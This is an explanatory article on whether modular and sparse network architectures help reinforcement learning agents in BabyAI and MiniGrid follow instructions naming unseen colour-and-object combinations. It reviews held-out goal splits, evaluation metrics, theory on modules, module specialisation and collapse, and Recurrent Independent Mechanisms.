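# Modularity and sparsity as inductive biases for systematic generalisation in reinforcement learning agents

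## What does it mean for an agent to generalise to unseen goals, and how is it tested?

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that acts in an environment) learns from a numerical reward which actions to take. In much of this research, the agent also receives an instruction such as "pick up the red ball", and a neural network chooses an action based on the instruction and what the agent observes. Systematic generalisation, also called compositional generalisation, is success on new combinations of parts that the agent encountered separately in training. For example, an agent that has learned "pick up the red ball" and "go to the blue box" has encountered every word in "pick up the blue ball", so it should be able to follow that instruction without practice, but neural agents often fail to do so.

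One kind of proposed remedy is to build the network from separate modules and limit which modules, objects and words can influence each other. Whether this helps depends a good deal on what an experiment counts as a new combination.

### Agents, goals and partial views

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function R and a distribution over starting states. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode, usually with a discount factor below 1 that shrinks later rewards. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

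*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adds a context to this model. The context is a seed, an identifier or a list of parameters that determines which variant of the environment the agent faces, and it stays constant within an episode. The agent trains on one set of contexts and is tested on another. Zero-shot means that it gets no further training on the test set.

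For an agent that follows instructions, the context is a starting layout plus an instruction. In *Inductive Biases for Zero-shot Systematic Generalization in Language-informed Reinforcement Learning*, Hashemi Dijujin, Razavi Rohani and colleagues (2025) write the policy as π(a_t | o_t, g), where o_t is what the agent observes at step t and g is the instruction, or goal. The reward also depends on g, so the agent is rewarded for reaching the red ball only if the instruction was to reach it. They divide the possible instructions into two non-overlapping sets, G_train and G_test, and the agent trains only on G_train, which makes the instructions in G_test the held-out goals.

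The policy takes an observation o_t rather than the full state because the environment is partially observable. If the agent faces a wall and the ball is behind it, the current observation does not show where the ball is. The agent therefore needs a memory, normally a recurrent network that carries a summary of the episode from step to step.

Imitation learning uses no reward. The network learns to predict an expert's next action from recorded demonstrations, much as a classifier learns labels. This requires an expert but far fewer episodes than reinforcement learning. *FOSSIL* (McCallum, Parekh and Suglia, 2025), a study of learning from flawed demonstrations, used about 12,000 demonstrations per task. The paper estimates that learning a comparable pick-up task by reinforcement takes 1.4 to 1.6 million episodes. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did no better than random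 on unseen goals when trained for at most 36,000 episodes. A difference between two architectures under one training method may well not carry over to the other method.

### Inductive biases, modules and three kinds of sparsity

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn popularised the term "systematicity" in 1988, according to *Compositional Generalization with Grounded Language Models* (2024). Researchers usually test neural networks for systematicity by training them on a finite set of items and combinations, then evaluating them on new combinations of the same items. Kirk and colleagues call this combinatorial interpolation.

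Unseen goals are a hard test because the training data do not determine how the agent should behave on them. Suppose an agent masters twelve goals such as "red ball" and "blue box". One possible policy looks up the colour and the type separately and searches for an object that matches both. Another stores twelve whole phrases, each with its own target. Both policies succeed on the training goals, but only the first works on "blue ball", because the second has nothing stored for that phrase. Kirk and colleagues argue more generally that improving generalisation without further assumptions is an underspecified problem, and that it is easy to design environments in which transfer to new contexts is impossible.

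An inductive bias supplies such an assumption. It is a preference for some solutions over others, which the designer builds into a learner before training, through the architecture or a training penalty. For example, some vision networks apply the same filter at every position, so what they learn about balls on the left also applies on the right.

The biases at issue here are modularity and sparsity. A module is a part of a network with its own parameters that can stay idle on some inputs and run on others. In a monolithic network all parameters take part in every computation. "Sparse" is a messier word, because researchers use it for three different limits:

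- Few modules active. A network may have ten modules and run only one or two of them at each step.
- Few entities interacting. An entity, or slot, is the vector that represents one object or one grid cell. If a view has 49 cells and each can draw on all the others, there are 49 × 48 = 2,352 ordered pairs. If each cell gets a single partner, there are 49.
- Few non-zero links. Here the limit falls on individual connections, for instance between words and object attributes. The word "red" might keep its link to colour and lose its links to shape.

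A network can have any of these kinds of sparsity without the others. The model of Hashemi Dijujin and colleagues has few active modules and few interacting entities, because each cell selects one learned rule and one partner cell. These kinds of sparsity are unrelated to sparse reward, which means that the agent rarely receives a reward.

### MiniGrid and BabyAI

Most of the experiments take place in small artificial worlds. *Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai et al., 2023) describes MiniGrid, a Python library of two-dimensional grids in which each tile is empty or holds one object, such as a wall, a key or a ball. The agent has seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens doors, for example) and done. By default, these actions have deterministic effects.

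The simplest instruction-following task uses the template "go to the {colour} {type}", with six colours (red, green, blue, purple, yellow, grey) and three types (key, ball, box). Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues note that one could encode such instructions as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1. If each whole instruction had its own position in the list, the encoding of "blue ball" would share nothing with that of "blue box", and no architecture could recover the connection. Systematic generalisation therefore requires the network to receive the words as separate parts.

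BabyAI, the platform that most of the instruction-following work uses, extends MiniGrid with a grammar of instructions and 19 levels of increasing difficulty. In the easy levels, the agent must go to an object in a single room. Harder levels add mazes, locked doors, objects that block the way, location phrases ("on your left") and commands joined by "and", "then" or "after you". The instructions resemble English but are generated from templates, and they may leave out an object's colour. The Farama Foundation now maintains the BabyAI levels as part of the MiniGrid library.

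In *BabyAI* (2018), the agent sees a 7 by 7 patch of the grid from its own position. Each cell is described by three numbers, which give the object's type, its colour and its state, such as open or closed. Because colour and type are separate numbers, the agent never has to work out an object's colour and shape from pixels. Hashemi Dijujin and colleagues consider this an advantage because it isolates reasoning from perception, but it also makes success here weak evidence about agents that see through a camera. McCallum and colleagues give their agents pixels instead.

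The agent receives a reward only at the end of the episode. An agent that completes the instruction in n steps, out of a limit of n_max, earns 1 − 0.9 × n/n_max, and an agent that fails earns 0. With a limit of 64 steps, success after 16 steps earns 0.775 and success on the last step earns 0.1.

### The standard parts

The networks that serve as baselines nearly all consist of the same few components.

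- A convolutional network (CNN) slides small filters over an image or grid, with the same weights everywhere, and outputs a grid of features.
- An LSTM (long short-term memory) reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a hidden state. Learned gates, with values between 0 and 1, control how much it stores, erases and passes on.
- A GRU (gated recurrent unit) does the same job with fewer gates. BabyAI agents typically use a GRU to read the sentence and an LSTM to remember the episode.
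- Attention compares a query vector with a set of key vectors, turns the similarities into weights that sum to 1, and returns the weighted average of the associated values.
- A Transformer stacks layers of attention in which every item can draw on every other, without any recurrence. The usual weights get small but never reach zero, so all entities interact unless the designer adds a hard choice.
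- FiLM (feature-wise linear modulation) lets a sentence adjust the processing of an image. It computes two numbers, γ_c and β_c, from the sentence vector for each feature channel c, and replaces the feature F_c with γ_c · F_c + β_c.

FiLM is nearly the opposite of a sparse link, because the two numbers it applies to each channel depend on the whole sentence. Every word can therefore rescale every channel in every cell.

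The original BabyAI agent combines a GRU, a CNN, FiLM layers and an LSTM. Hashemi Dijujin and colleagues compare their model with that agent, with a simpler one that appends the sentence vector to the output of the memory, and with one that uses attention to match the sentence to locations in the view. Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues (2020) made three minor changes to the original agent in *BabyAI 1.1*, which raised its success rate under imitation learning on the hardest level from 77% to 90.4%. This gain is as large as some that papers attribute to a new architecture, so comparisons with untuned baselines deserve some suspicion.

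### How researchers score an agent

The success rate is the share of test episodes in which the agent completes the instruction within the step limit. Mean return is the average reward per episode, which is also lower when the agent takes unnecessary steps, so an agent can have a high success rate but a much lower mean return. For example, one baseline from Hashemi Dijujin and colleagues, which has no network between the observation and the memory, succeeded in 93% of held-out episodes on the PutNextLocal level but had a mean return of only 0.53.

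The generalisation gap is performance on training goals minus performance on held-out goals:

GenGap(π) = R(π, training contexts) − R(π, test contexts)

where R is the expected return. A small gap sounds good, but an agent that acts at random also has a gap of about zero, as Kirk and colleagues warn. This happens in practice. On PutNextLocal, the FiLM baseline had a gap of just 0.04, and it succeeded on 16% of held-out episodes. It had barely learned the training goals either. Kirk and colleagues recommend test performance as the main measure, with the gap as a supplement, and that seems right.

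Some papers also measure sample efficiency, which Hashemi Dijujin and colleagues define as the number of training frames an agent needs before it reaches a 90% success rate on held-out goals and stays there.

### A worked split

Six colours and three types give 18 descriptions. On four of their six levels, Hashemi Dijujin and colleagues reserve six of these for testing:

| | ball | box | key |
|---|---|---|---|
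| red | train | held out | train |
| yellow | train | held out | train |
| green | held out | train | train |
| blue | held out | train | train |
| purple | train | train | held out |
| grey | train | train | held out |

Training includes two of the three object types for each colour, and four of the six colours for each type. The agent never receives an instruction about a blue ball, but it does receive instructions about blue boxes and blue keys, and about balls in red, yellow, purple and grey. Coverage, the share of possible combinations that appear in training, is 12 out of 18, spread evenly across colours and types.

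In BabyAI, a random seed fixes both the starting layout and the instruction. Ordinary BabyAI experiments test agents on new seeds, which change the room but can easily repeat an instruction from training. Kirk and colleagues regard this kind of test as little more than a check on memorisation. To test systematic generalisation, Hashemi Dijujin and colleagues search each instruction for the held-out phrases and set the seed aside if they find one.

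Holding out 6 of the 18 object descriptions removes more than a third of the goals on levels whose instructions name more than one object. For example, "Put the red ball next to the grey box" contains two descriptions. If the two must differ, there are 18 × 17 = 306 possible pairs, and only 12 × 11 = 132 of them avoid every held-out description, so training covers 43% of the goals. Of the 174 held-out goals, 144 pair one familiar object with one unfamiliar one.

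The filter applies only to the text of the instruction. While the agent is on its way to a green key, a blue ball may be in the room as a distractor, an object that the instruction does not mention. So the agent has seen blue balls, possibly thousands of them, and has learned to walk around them. At test time, a blue ball is the goal for the first time. This makes the test easier in one respect, since the input is familiar, but it might also make it harder if training has taught the agent never to approach blue balls. BabyAI's grammar can also drop the colour, so "pick up the ball" could send an agent to a blue ball during training without being filtered out. The templates that Hashemi Dijujin and colleagues list all include a colour, so this probably did not affect their results, but anyone who reuses the method on other levels would need to check.

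The other two levels use different splits. In OpenDoorsOrder, the agent opens coloured doors in a given order, and the held-out goals are six orders, such as "open the blue door, then open the yellow door". The level also has instructions such as "open the yellow door after you open the blue door", which means the same thing but which a search for the exact phrase would miss. In Synth, most of the held-out phrases are a milder kind of novelty because they include the verb. For example, training excludes "go to the red box" but allows "pick up the red box".

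### What counts as a systematic test

BabyAI's designers did not have such splits in mind, and McCallum and colleagues describe two problems with adapting it. First, filtering scales badly, because the experimenter has to generate missions at random and discard those that do not fit. If the generator drew evenly from 18 descriptions and four location phrases, a particular combination would appear once in 72 missions on average, and every further condition would make it rarer. Second, BabyAI places the objects before deriving an instruction from them, so many missions in a level meant to exercise a skill, such as understanding "on your left", do not require it.

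The second problem is serious because an agent can reach a respectable success rate on held-out goals by using only half of the instruction. Suppose a room contains four different objects drawn at random from the 18, and the instruction names one of them by colour and type. An agent that attends only to type, and picks at random among the matching objects, chooses the right one 63% of the time. An agent that does the same with colour is right 83% of the time, although neither agent combines colour and type.

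BABYAI-XGEN, the modified environment that McCallum and colleagues released in 2025, addresses this by choosing the mission first and building the room around it. The experimenter specifies the permitted colour and type combinations for goals and distractors, along with locations, room size, number of objects, door states and instruction length. One setting adds a distractor for each attribute of the goal. If the goal is a yellow ball, the room also contains a ball of another colour and another yellow object, so an agent that ignores one of the words has at best an even chance on its first try. To test new pairs, McCallum and colleagues remove yellow balls from training entirely, both as goals and as distractors. Their agent has seen 17 of the 18 combinations, a larger share than in the split above, but never the one it must find.

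Papers use several kinds of test and are not consistent about which they call systematic. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, attribute part of the long dispute over neural networks to this lack of agreement. They separate systematicity, the recombination of known parts, from productivity, the ability to go beyond the lengths seen in training, and from three further properties that concern synonyms, the order in which parts combine, and exceptions to rules. In instruction following, a new pairing of colour and type tests systematicity, as does a new order of familiar subtasks. A longer chain of subtasks tests productivity, as does a larger maze under the definition McCallum and colleagues use. In *Zero-Shot Compositional Policy Learning via Language Grounding*, Cao, Wang and colleagues instead hold out pairings of colour and effect. Their BabyAI++ adds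 coloured floor tiles with special effects, such as traps, and text that explains which colour has which effect. gSCAN, another grid-world benchmark, has a separate test set for each kind of novelty.

The differences are large enough to swamp most comparisons between architectures. McCallum and colleagues trained the same kind of Transformer by plain imitation of near-optimal demonstrations and ran it on several tests:

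| What is new at test time | Example | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A colour and type pair | yellow ball | 16.9% |
| A colour | any yellow object as the goal | 13.5% |
| A location word | "left" | 4.9% |
| A longer instruction | three subtasks after training on two | 10.0% |
| A larger maze | 3 × 3 rooms after at most 2 × 2 | 70.3% |
| More obstacles | a more crowded room | 82.2% |

The average over all of these is 33.1%, which is not representative of any of them. The 70.3% is not evidence that the agent can recombine words, because an agent can cope with a bigger maze while pursuing goals it has met many times before. This network can also do better than 16.9%. When McCallum and colleagues added flawed demonstrations and feedback on the mistakes, success on yellow balls rose to around 70% with the same Transformer backbone.

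## Why would modules and sparse interactions help, and under what conditions?

When a network trained on yellow objects and on balls cannot find a yellow ball, supporters of modular networks attribute the failure to how the network stores what it has learned.

### Sums and products

Suppose every instruction consists of a verb, a colour and an object type, and there are 4 verbs, 6 colours and 3 types. These 13 words form 4 × 6 × 3 = 72 instructions. A learner that stores a separate response for each instruction has to practise all 72, while one that stores the contribution of each word once has 13 things to learn. If a seventh colour is added, the first learner has to practise 12 more instructions and the second has to learn one more word.

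How many examples the word-by-word learner needs depends on how the words combine. In the simplest case, each word contributes a number and the right response is the sum. This gives 13 unknown numbers, but raising every colour's number by 1 and lowering every type's by 1 leaves all the sums unchanged, as does the same shift between colours and verbs. The data therefore have to fix only 11 quantities, and 11 well-chosen instructions determine the response to the other 61. With colours and types alone, 8 well-chosen pairs of the 18 would be enough. Hashemi Dijujin and colleagues train on 12.

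Combinations of objects multiply in the same way as combinations of words, but sparse interactions reduce how much the learner has to master. Five objects with 18 possible descriptions each can form 18⁵ = 1,889,568 arrangements. If what happens to an object depends on at most one other object, the learner has to master no more than 18 × 18 = 324 pairs, and every arrangement is made up of pairs it already knows.

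Even if the data could determine the word-by-word solution, training may not find it. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) reports a search through trained networks for the subsets of weights responsible for particular subtasks. Ordinary networks had weights that served only certain combinations of commands, even though the same rules governed all combinations.

### Independent mechanisms

The counting argument assumes that the world divides into parts in the same way as the instructions do. Researchers usually justify this assumption with the principle of independent causal mechanisms, from the study of causality. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) states the principle that the process that generates a system's variables consists of autonomous modules that do not inform or influence each other. A mechanism here is the conditional distribution of a variable given its causes.

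*Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) applies the principle to neural networks and infers from it that intervening on one mechanism leaves the others unchanged, and that knowing some mechanisms gives no information about another. To make "no information" precise, one can write each mechanism as a bit string. If the mechanisms are independent, compressing the strings together saves no space over compressing them separately.

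Independent mechanisms can still interact. *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (2019) gives the example of two balls, which one can model as separate mechanisms even though the Earth attracts both and they attract each other weakly.

The principle matters for generalisation because of a companion hypothesis, the sparse mechanism shift, under which a small change in circumstances usually changes only a few mechanisms. If the goal switches from a red ball to a blue one, the part of the agent that recognises the target must change, while the parts that walk and pick things up can stay the same. *Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms* (2017) turned this into a training method. Its data have passed through several unknown transformations, and small networks called experts compete for each data point, which pushes each expert to specialise in undoing one transformation.

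Grid worlds fit the principle unusually well because programmers wrote them as collections of separate rules. In MiniGrid, picking up works the same way for a key, a ball or a box, although colour does matter for locked doors, which open only with a key of the same colour. In a real kitchen, how to pick up a pan depends on whether it is hot and what is in it. MiniGrid therefore tests whether a network can exploit separate rules when they exist, but it is a weak test of whether the real world is made of such rules.

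### Which combinations must occur in training

Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Modular Solutions that Generalize Compositionally*, turned the counting argument into a theorem. They use a teacher network and a student network. The teacher has M modules, which are matrices of weights Θ₁ to Θ_M, and for each task it builds its first layer as a weighted sum of a few of them:

W = z₁Θ₁ + z₂Θ₂ + … + z_MΘ_M

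The list of numbers z is the task's code, and most of its entries are zero. A network that generates another network's weights this way is called a hypernetwork. The student has the same form as the teacher, but it must learn both the modules and the codes from only the inputs and the teacher's outputs.

Schug and colleagues prove that a student that fits its training tasks perfectly can also fit every other combination of modules, under three main conditions. Every module must appear in some training task. The training tasks must be connected, so that any two are linked by a chain of tasks in which each shares a module with the next. And the student must not have excess capacity, because a student with as many modules as there are tasks could learn a separate module for each task without finding the shared structure.

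Connection is the least obvious of these conditions. Suppose there are six modules that occur two at a time, and the student trains on the pairs 1+2, 2+3, 4+5 and 5+6. These pairs cover all six modules, but the student will probably fail on 1+6. No training task links the group {1, 2, 3} to the group {4, 5, 6}, so the student may have arranged its hidden neurons in a different order for each group, in which case modules from the two groups would not fit together. Adding the pair 3+4 solves the problem, so five of the 15 possible pairs are enough. With 20 modules, it would take 19 of the 190 pairs. For each pair, the student needs three tasks that mix the two modules in different proportions.

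The split from the previous section would pass this test if each colour and each type were a module. Balls and boxes share purple and grey, and balls and keys share red and yellow, so all three types are connected through shared colours. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues derive related conditions, which also concern the combinations in the training data and the model's architecture.

However, the theorem's setting differs from that of an agent that follows instructions. The theorem assumes unlimited data for every training task, and it lets the student adjust the code z using demonstrations of the new task. An agent that hears "pick up the blue ball" for the first time has no demonstrations. It must also have learned which modules to use for which words, which the theorem does not cover.

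Schug and colleagues did find that the result holds with limited data. When the conditions were met, hypernetworks generalised to held-out combinations and two monolithic architectures did not, including on tasks where the network had to learn a policy for compositional goals. But the match between the student's modules and the teacher's was sensitive to making the student larger than the teacher. This is a problem in practice because nobody knows how many modules the task has, and people tend to choose a larger network to be safe.

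### How the need for data grows with the input

So far the parts have been given, but an agent in BabyAI has to find them in an observation of 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 numbers. In *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked how the number of training samples a network needs depends on the intrinsic dimension m, the number of independent ways the input varies.

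Their theory treats the output of a network as a linear function of its parameters, a common simplification. The function to be learned has infinitely many components, of which a network with p parameters can control only p. The share of the target's variance that remains out of reach is

(p + 1)^(−Ω^(−m))

where Ω is a constant. If Ω is above 1, the exponent shrinks towards zero as m grows, so extra parameters achieve less and less. To see how fast, take Ω = 1.5, a value chosen only for illustration, and 1,000 parameters. At two dimensions the network misses about 5% of the variance, and at nine dimensions about 84%. Boopathy and colleagues conclude that a monolithic network needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with m.

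Their modular network is a sum of smaller networks, each of which receives only a b-dimensional projection of the input. If the target has the same structure, b replaces m in the exponent. With b = 2, the 5% in the example stays at 5% whether the full input has two dimensions or two hundred. The error doesn't depend on m when there are more samples than parameters, and it grows only linearly with m when there are fewer.

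The gain in this result comes entirely from the bottleneck, because a module that receives the whole input has b = m and gains nothing. The theory therefore supports using modules with sparse inputs, but gives little reason to expect a benefit from merely dividing a network into parts.

The theory also makes the strong assumptions that the task is a sum of low-dimensional pieces, that the network adds up its modules' outputs, and that the projections are linear. Boopathy and colleagues expect similar results for networks that choose between modules, but do not prove any.

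In Boopathy and colleagues' experiments, trained networks did not always match the theory. On a task built from sums of sine waves, each along its own hidden direction, a modular network with ordinary random initialisation needed more samples than a monolithic one to reach the same error. They attribute this to the difficulty of optimising modular architectures. On a nonlinear variant with five modules, the modular network did better, with a test loss of 0.56 compared with 1.30 for the monolithic one.

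They devised a learning rule that runs before normal training and searches for the projection that lets each module fit the data with the smallest weights. They reasoned that a wrong projection makes the data harder to fit. Gradient descent then trains the whole network. The rule reduced the loss on the nonlinear task to 0.39. It also worked best on a task in which the network classifies several small photographs at once, including combinations of classes that never occurred in training. Even with the rule, the number of samples still grew with the dimension, contrary to the theory.

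### Finding the modules or starting with them

If ordinary training has trouble finding modules, a penalty might push it towards them. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, were inspired by biological neurons, whose firing gets noisier as it gets stronger. They trained a network with four inputs and four outputs, where each output depends on just one input. The network mixed all the inputs together when trained without noise, but separated into four channels when they added noise that grew with each neuron's activity.

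The same thing happened without any noise when they added a penalty to the training loss. For each neuron, the penalty multiplies the squared activity by the squared weights of its outgoing connections:

L_WA = Σ W² h²

Here h is the neuron's activity, W is the weight of one outgoing connection, and the sum runs over all connections. An ordinary penalty on the weights alone did not separate the channels.

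But even with the penalty, finding modules takes a lot of data. To discover that an output ignores a certain input, the network needs training points that are close together but differ in that input, and these become rare as the number of inputs D grows. Qian and colleagues estimate that the data required grow roughly as D × k^D, where k is the number of points that a single input would need. With k = 10, that is 40,000 points for four inputs and 6 million for six. A learner that knew in advance which input goes with which output would need about 10, since each example gives information about every output. Their measurements also showed exponential growth as D increased.

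They then gave a network the right modules from the start. The task was to learn a bell-shaped function of two inputs,

f(x₁, x₂) = exp(−(x₁² + x₂²) / 2σ²)

with σ = 0.5. The training points all had x₁ and x₂ of the same sign, and the test points had opposite signs. Every value of x₁ and every value of x₂ occurred in training, so this is a numerical cousin of holding out the blue ball.

Qian and colleagues compared a modular network, a fully connected network and a bottleneck network. In the modular network, x₁ and x₂ pass through separate channels that join later. The bottleneck network is like the modular one except that its first hidden layer is fully connected, so the inputs mix before they reach the narrow part. The modular network's loss on the test quadrants was nearly identical to its training loss, and each channel had learned the square of its input, up to a scale and a constant.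 The other two networks did much worse on the test quadrants than on the training quadrants. The bottleneck network's failure suggests that narrow channels do not help unless they are separate from the start.

In 2 or 3 of the 20 runs, the modular network learned a different function that is just as correct on the training quadrants but has a false ridge in the others. Qian and colleagues left out the five highest and five lowest losses when they averaged the runs, so the averages don't reflect these failures. I think their theoretical point holds only in a weaker form, which is that the architecture removes many wrong solutions but not all.

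The experiment also relies on a designer who knows which input belongs in which channel. This is easy with two numbers, but for an instruction-following agent the designer would need to know in advance which parts of the observation and the instruction each module should receive.

### Why shortcuts keep modules from specialising

A module of the right size in the right place in the network can still learn the wrong thing. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) analysed this in *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, using a family of small datasets that resemble instruction following. In one of them, an agent must reach one of eight objects, each large or small, square or circular, and red or blue. The agent receives these three features and a one-hot identity code with one position for each object. It must output the turns that lead to the object, which depend only on the features, and a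 memorised behaviour unique to that object.

The network can predict the turns from either the features or the identity code. Both methods work on the training data, but only the features help with a new object. Jarvis and colleagues describe this difference using the rank of the data, roughly the number of independent examples that a linear learner needs. The full dataset has rank 8, so the learner must see every object. The part that links features to turns has rank 3, and three objects drawn at random are enough to learn it 57% of the time. Four are enough 91% of the time.

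An ordinary network does not take advantage of this. Jarvis and colleagues worked out exactly how a linear network with one hidden layer learns by gradient descent from small random weights. It learns the correlations in the data as a series of modes, each linking an input pattern to an output pattern. The mode that carries the turns contains the identity code as well as the features, because the two are correlated in training, so the turns depend partly on the code however long training lasts. For every dataset in the family, a dense network fails to learn a fully systematic mapping.

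The dense network never becomes fully systematic, but in some datasets the identity code's share of the input pattern may be too small to matter. The paper's formulas imply that, with n features and one code of unit strength, this share is 1/(2ⁿ + 1), which is a ninth for three features and about a thousandth for ten.

Modules make the mapping systematic only if they divide the problem perfectly. Giving the turns and the memorised behaviour separate hidden layers removes some of the interference, but the turns still depend on the identity code if their module receives it. The mapping becomes systematic when one module gets only features and produces only turns. If any object-specific information reaches that module, the advantage disappears. Jarvis and colleagues give the example of a module that should learn the colour red from pictures in which many red things are Ferraris. The module may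 learn to detect the logo instead, and then look for car parts when someone asks for the red ball.

They tested the prediction on nonlinear networks using images of three handwritten digits. The network had to label each digit separately and also classify the whole number as one of 1,000 categories, 0 to 999. In a single convolutional network, the whole-number task interfered with the digit task. When two half-sized networks handled the tasks separately, only the digit labels generalised well.

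Luketina et al. (2024), in *Compositional Interfaces for Compositional Generalization*, did something similar with agents. They assembled environments from a large set of observation, action and instruction spaces, and used modules that match these components. The agents generalised to combinations of spaces they had not trained on, including harder ones. Here too, the designer decides which module handles which component.

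### Do modules find their own roles?

Usually nobody can assign roles to the modules by hand, so training has to do it. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested how well that works on artificial data where they knew the right assignment. Each example contains an input x and a label c that identifies the rule to apply. With the input (1, 2), for instance, one rule might add the numbers to give 3 and another multiply them to give 2. Most of the actual rules were simple, such as different weighted sums of two numbers. The number of rules R ranged from 2 to 32, and every modular network had R modules.

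They compared four kinds of model, with roughly equal numbers of parameters:

| Model | How it produces an answer |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | One network receives x and c and has no modules. |
| Modular | Each module receives x and c, and outputs an answer and a score. The scores set the weights in an average of the answers. |
| Modular-op | As above, but the weights depend only on the rule label c, so x cannot distract the choice. |
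| GT-Modular | The true rule sets the weights, so each rule has its own module from the start ("GT" stands for ground truth). |

Each step down the table narrows the set of functions the model can represent. A large enough monolithic network could in principle represent any function the other models can, so any advantage of modularity must come from this narrowing.

Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models, covering three architectures (simple feedforward networks, attention and recurrent networks), five sizes and both regression and classification. GT-Modular performed best in most comparisons, and its advantage was largest when there were many rules. The ordinary modular network beat the monolithic one overall, but often only by a small margin. With few rules, the monolithic network did about as well and sometimes better. Perfect specialisation therefore helps, but ordinary training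 does not produce it. Modular-op came closer but also fell short, even though it chose modules from the rule label alone.

To find out what went wrong, Mittal and colleagues measured collapse, the state in which some modules are hardly ever used. If all R rules are equally common, each of the R modules should handle a share 1/R of the data. The metric Collapse-Worst looks at the least-used module:

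C_W = 1 − R × min p(m)

where p(m) is the average activation of module m. With four modules that each handle 25%, C_W = 1 − 4 × 0.25 = 0. If the shares are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, it is 1 − 4 × 0.10 = 0.6. If one module never activates, it is 1, whatever the others do. A companion metric, Collapse-Avg, measures under-use across all the modules.

Modules that activate at random are used evenly without specialising, so the specialisation metrics compare modules with rules. Alignment measures how far the activations are from a perfect one-to-one assignment. Inverse Mutual Information is 0 if the choice of module fully identifies the rule and 1 if it gives no information about the rule. If there are four rules and four modules, and two modules handle one rule each, one handles two rules and one is never used, Collapse-Worst takes its maximum value of 1. Inverse Mutual Information is only 0.25,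 because the choice of module still gives most of the information about the rule. With random activation, Collapse-Worst is 0 and Inverse Mutual Information is 1. A third metric, Adaptation, measures whether the use of modules changes to match when some rules become rarer.

On all of these, the trained modular networks fell well short of GT-Modular, and both collapse and poor specialisation got worse as the number of rules increased. This is a problem for the counting argument, under which the savings should be greatest when there are many parts.

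Still, the study is weaker evidence about unseen goals than it might appear. Its out-of-distribution tests used inputs with a larger variance and, for attention and recurrent networks, sequences of different lengths, for example 30 items after training on 10. None of the tests withheld a combination of rules, which Mittal and colleagues list as future work. The networks also received fresh data at every training step. The theoretical case for modules is mainly that they need less data, so the experiments left out the situation in which modules should help most. The study did not tune hyperparameters such as the learning rate, and all its modular networks blended their modules softly instead of choosing one. The finding that ordinary training leaves modules idle or poorly specialised is solid for these tasks, but the experiments do not measure how much this harms an agent's performance on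 held-out goals.

### Keeping every module in use

Mittal and colleagues suggested remedies such as penalties that balance the load between modules. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) offer a recent version in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*. They explain that collapse reinforces itself because a module that happens to respond a little more strongly receives more examples, so it gets more training and then responds more strongly still.

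The method divides a layer into groups of neurons and, for each input, keeps only the group with the strongest response. It adds a penalty to the training loss, equal to the average entropy of the individual choices minus the entropy of the overall group usage across a batch. Entropy is 0 when one option has all the probability and log K when K options are equally likely. The first part of the penalty, the sharpness term, is therefore lowest when the choice for each input is confident, and the second, the balance term, is lowest when the batch uses the groups evenly.

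With four groups, the penalty is 0 − 0 = 0 if every input is sent confidently to the same group, and 1.39 − 1.39 = 0 if every input is spread evenly over all four. It reaches its lowest possible value, 0 − 1.39 = −1.39, when each input is sent confidently to one group and all four groups are used equally. The penalty therefore discourages both using only one group and spreading each input over many, without any information about which group should do what.

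On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the ordinary network. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, went to the same group about three times as often as expected by chance. When Rossigneux and Haroun kept all the groups active in training and used only one at test time, the groups also specialised, but they depended on each other and did not work well alone.

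The balance term assumes that the groups should be about equally busy. That suits a dataset with evenly sized classes better than an agent that spends most of its steps walking and only a few opening doors. A network can also use all its modules evenly and still divide the task badly, with one module for red balls and another for blue boxes. Rossigneux and Haroun tested only image classification, with no held-out combinations, so it is unclear whether their remedy would help an agent find the blue ball.

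## Do recurrent modules that compete for the input help?

Rossigneux and Haroun made groups of neurons compete inside an image classifier. Goyal, Lamb and colleagues had tried competition inside agents seven years earlier, in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*. Their RIMs architecture replaces the LSTM that normally serves as an agent's memory with several smaller LSTMs, called modules. At each step, only the modules that respond most strongly to the input change their state.

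The argument for this design starts from a world of, say, five processes that never affect each other. An ordinary recurrent network can track them separately only if 80% of its recurrent weights are exactly zero (for n processes, the share is (n − 1)/n), and ordinary training does little to make them zero. RIMs have these zeros from the start because each module has its own recurrent weights. In a memory of 600 units, a full recurrent weight matrix has 360,000 entries, while six modules of 100 units need 60,000, although the attention that connects the modules adds some back.

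### One time step

The memory consists of N vectors, h₁ to h_N, one per module. The observation is a set of elements, for instance one vector per grid cell. These elements form the rows of a matrix X, along with a row of zeros called the null element. Each step has three stages.

1. Input attention. Module j reads a weighted average of the elements:

   A_j = softmax( h_j W_j^q (X W^e)ᵀ / √d ) X W^v

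Here h_j W_j^q is the module's query, the rows of X W^e are the keys, the rows of X W^v are the values, and d is the length of a key. The k modules that put the least weight on the null element become active. Each active module then runs its own LSTM or GRU on its old state and A_j, while the other modules keep their state unchanged. To communicate, each active module computes a second query, compares it with keys from all N modules, and adds the resulting weighted average to its own state.

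In an example with invented numbers, N = 5 and k = 3. The agent sees a red ball, a blue box and a wall, so X has four rows, one for each object and a null row. The null row is all zeros, so its score is always 0. Module 1 scores the ball 2, the box 1 and the wall −1. The softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.64, 0.24 and 0.03, and leaves 0.09 for the null row. Module 1 therefore reads mostly the ball.

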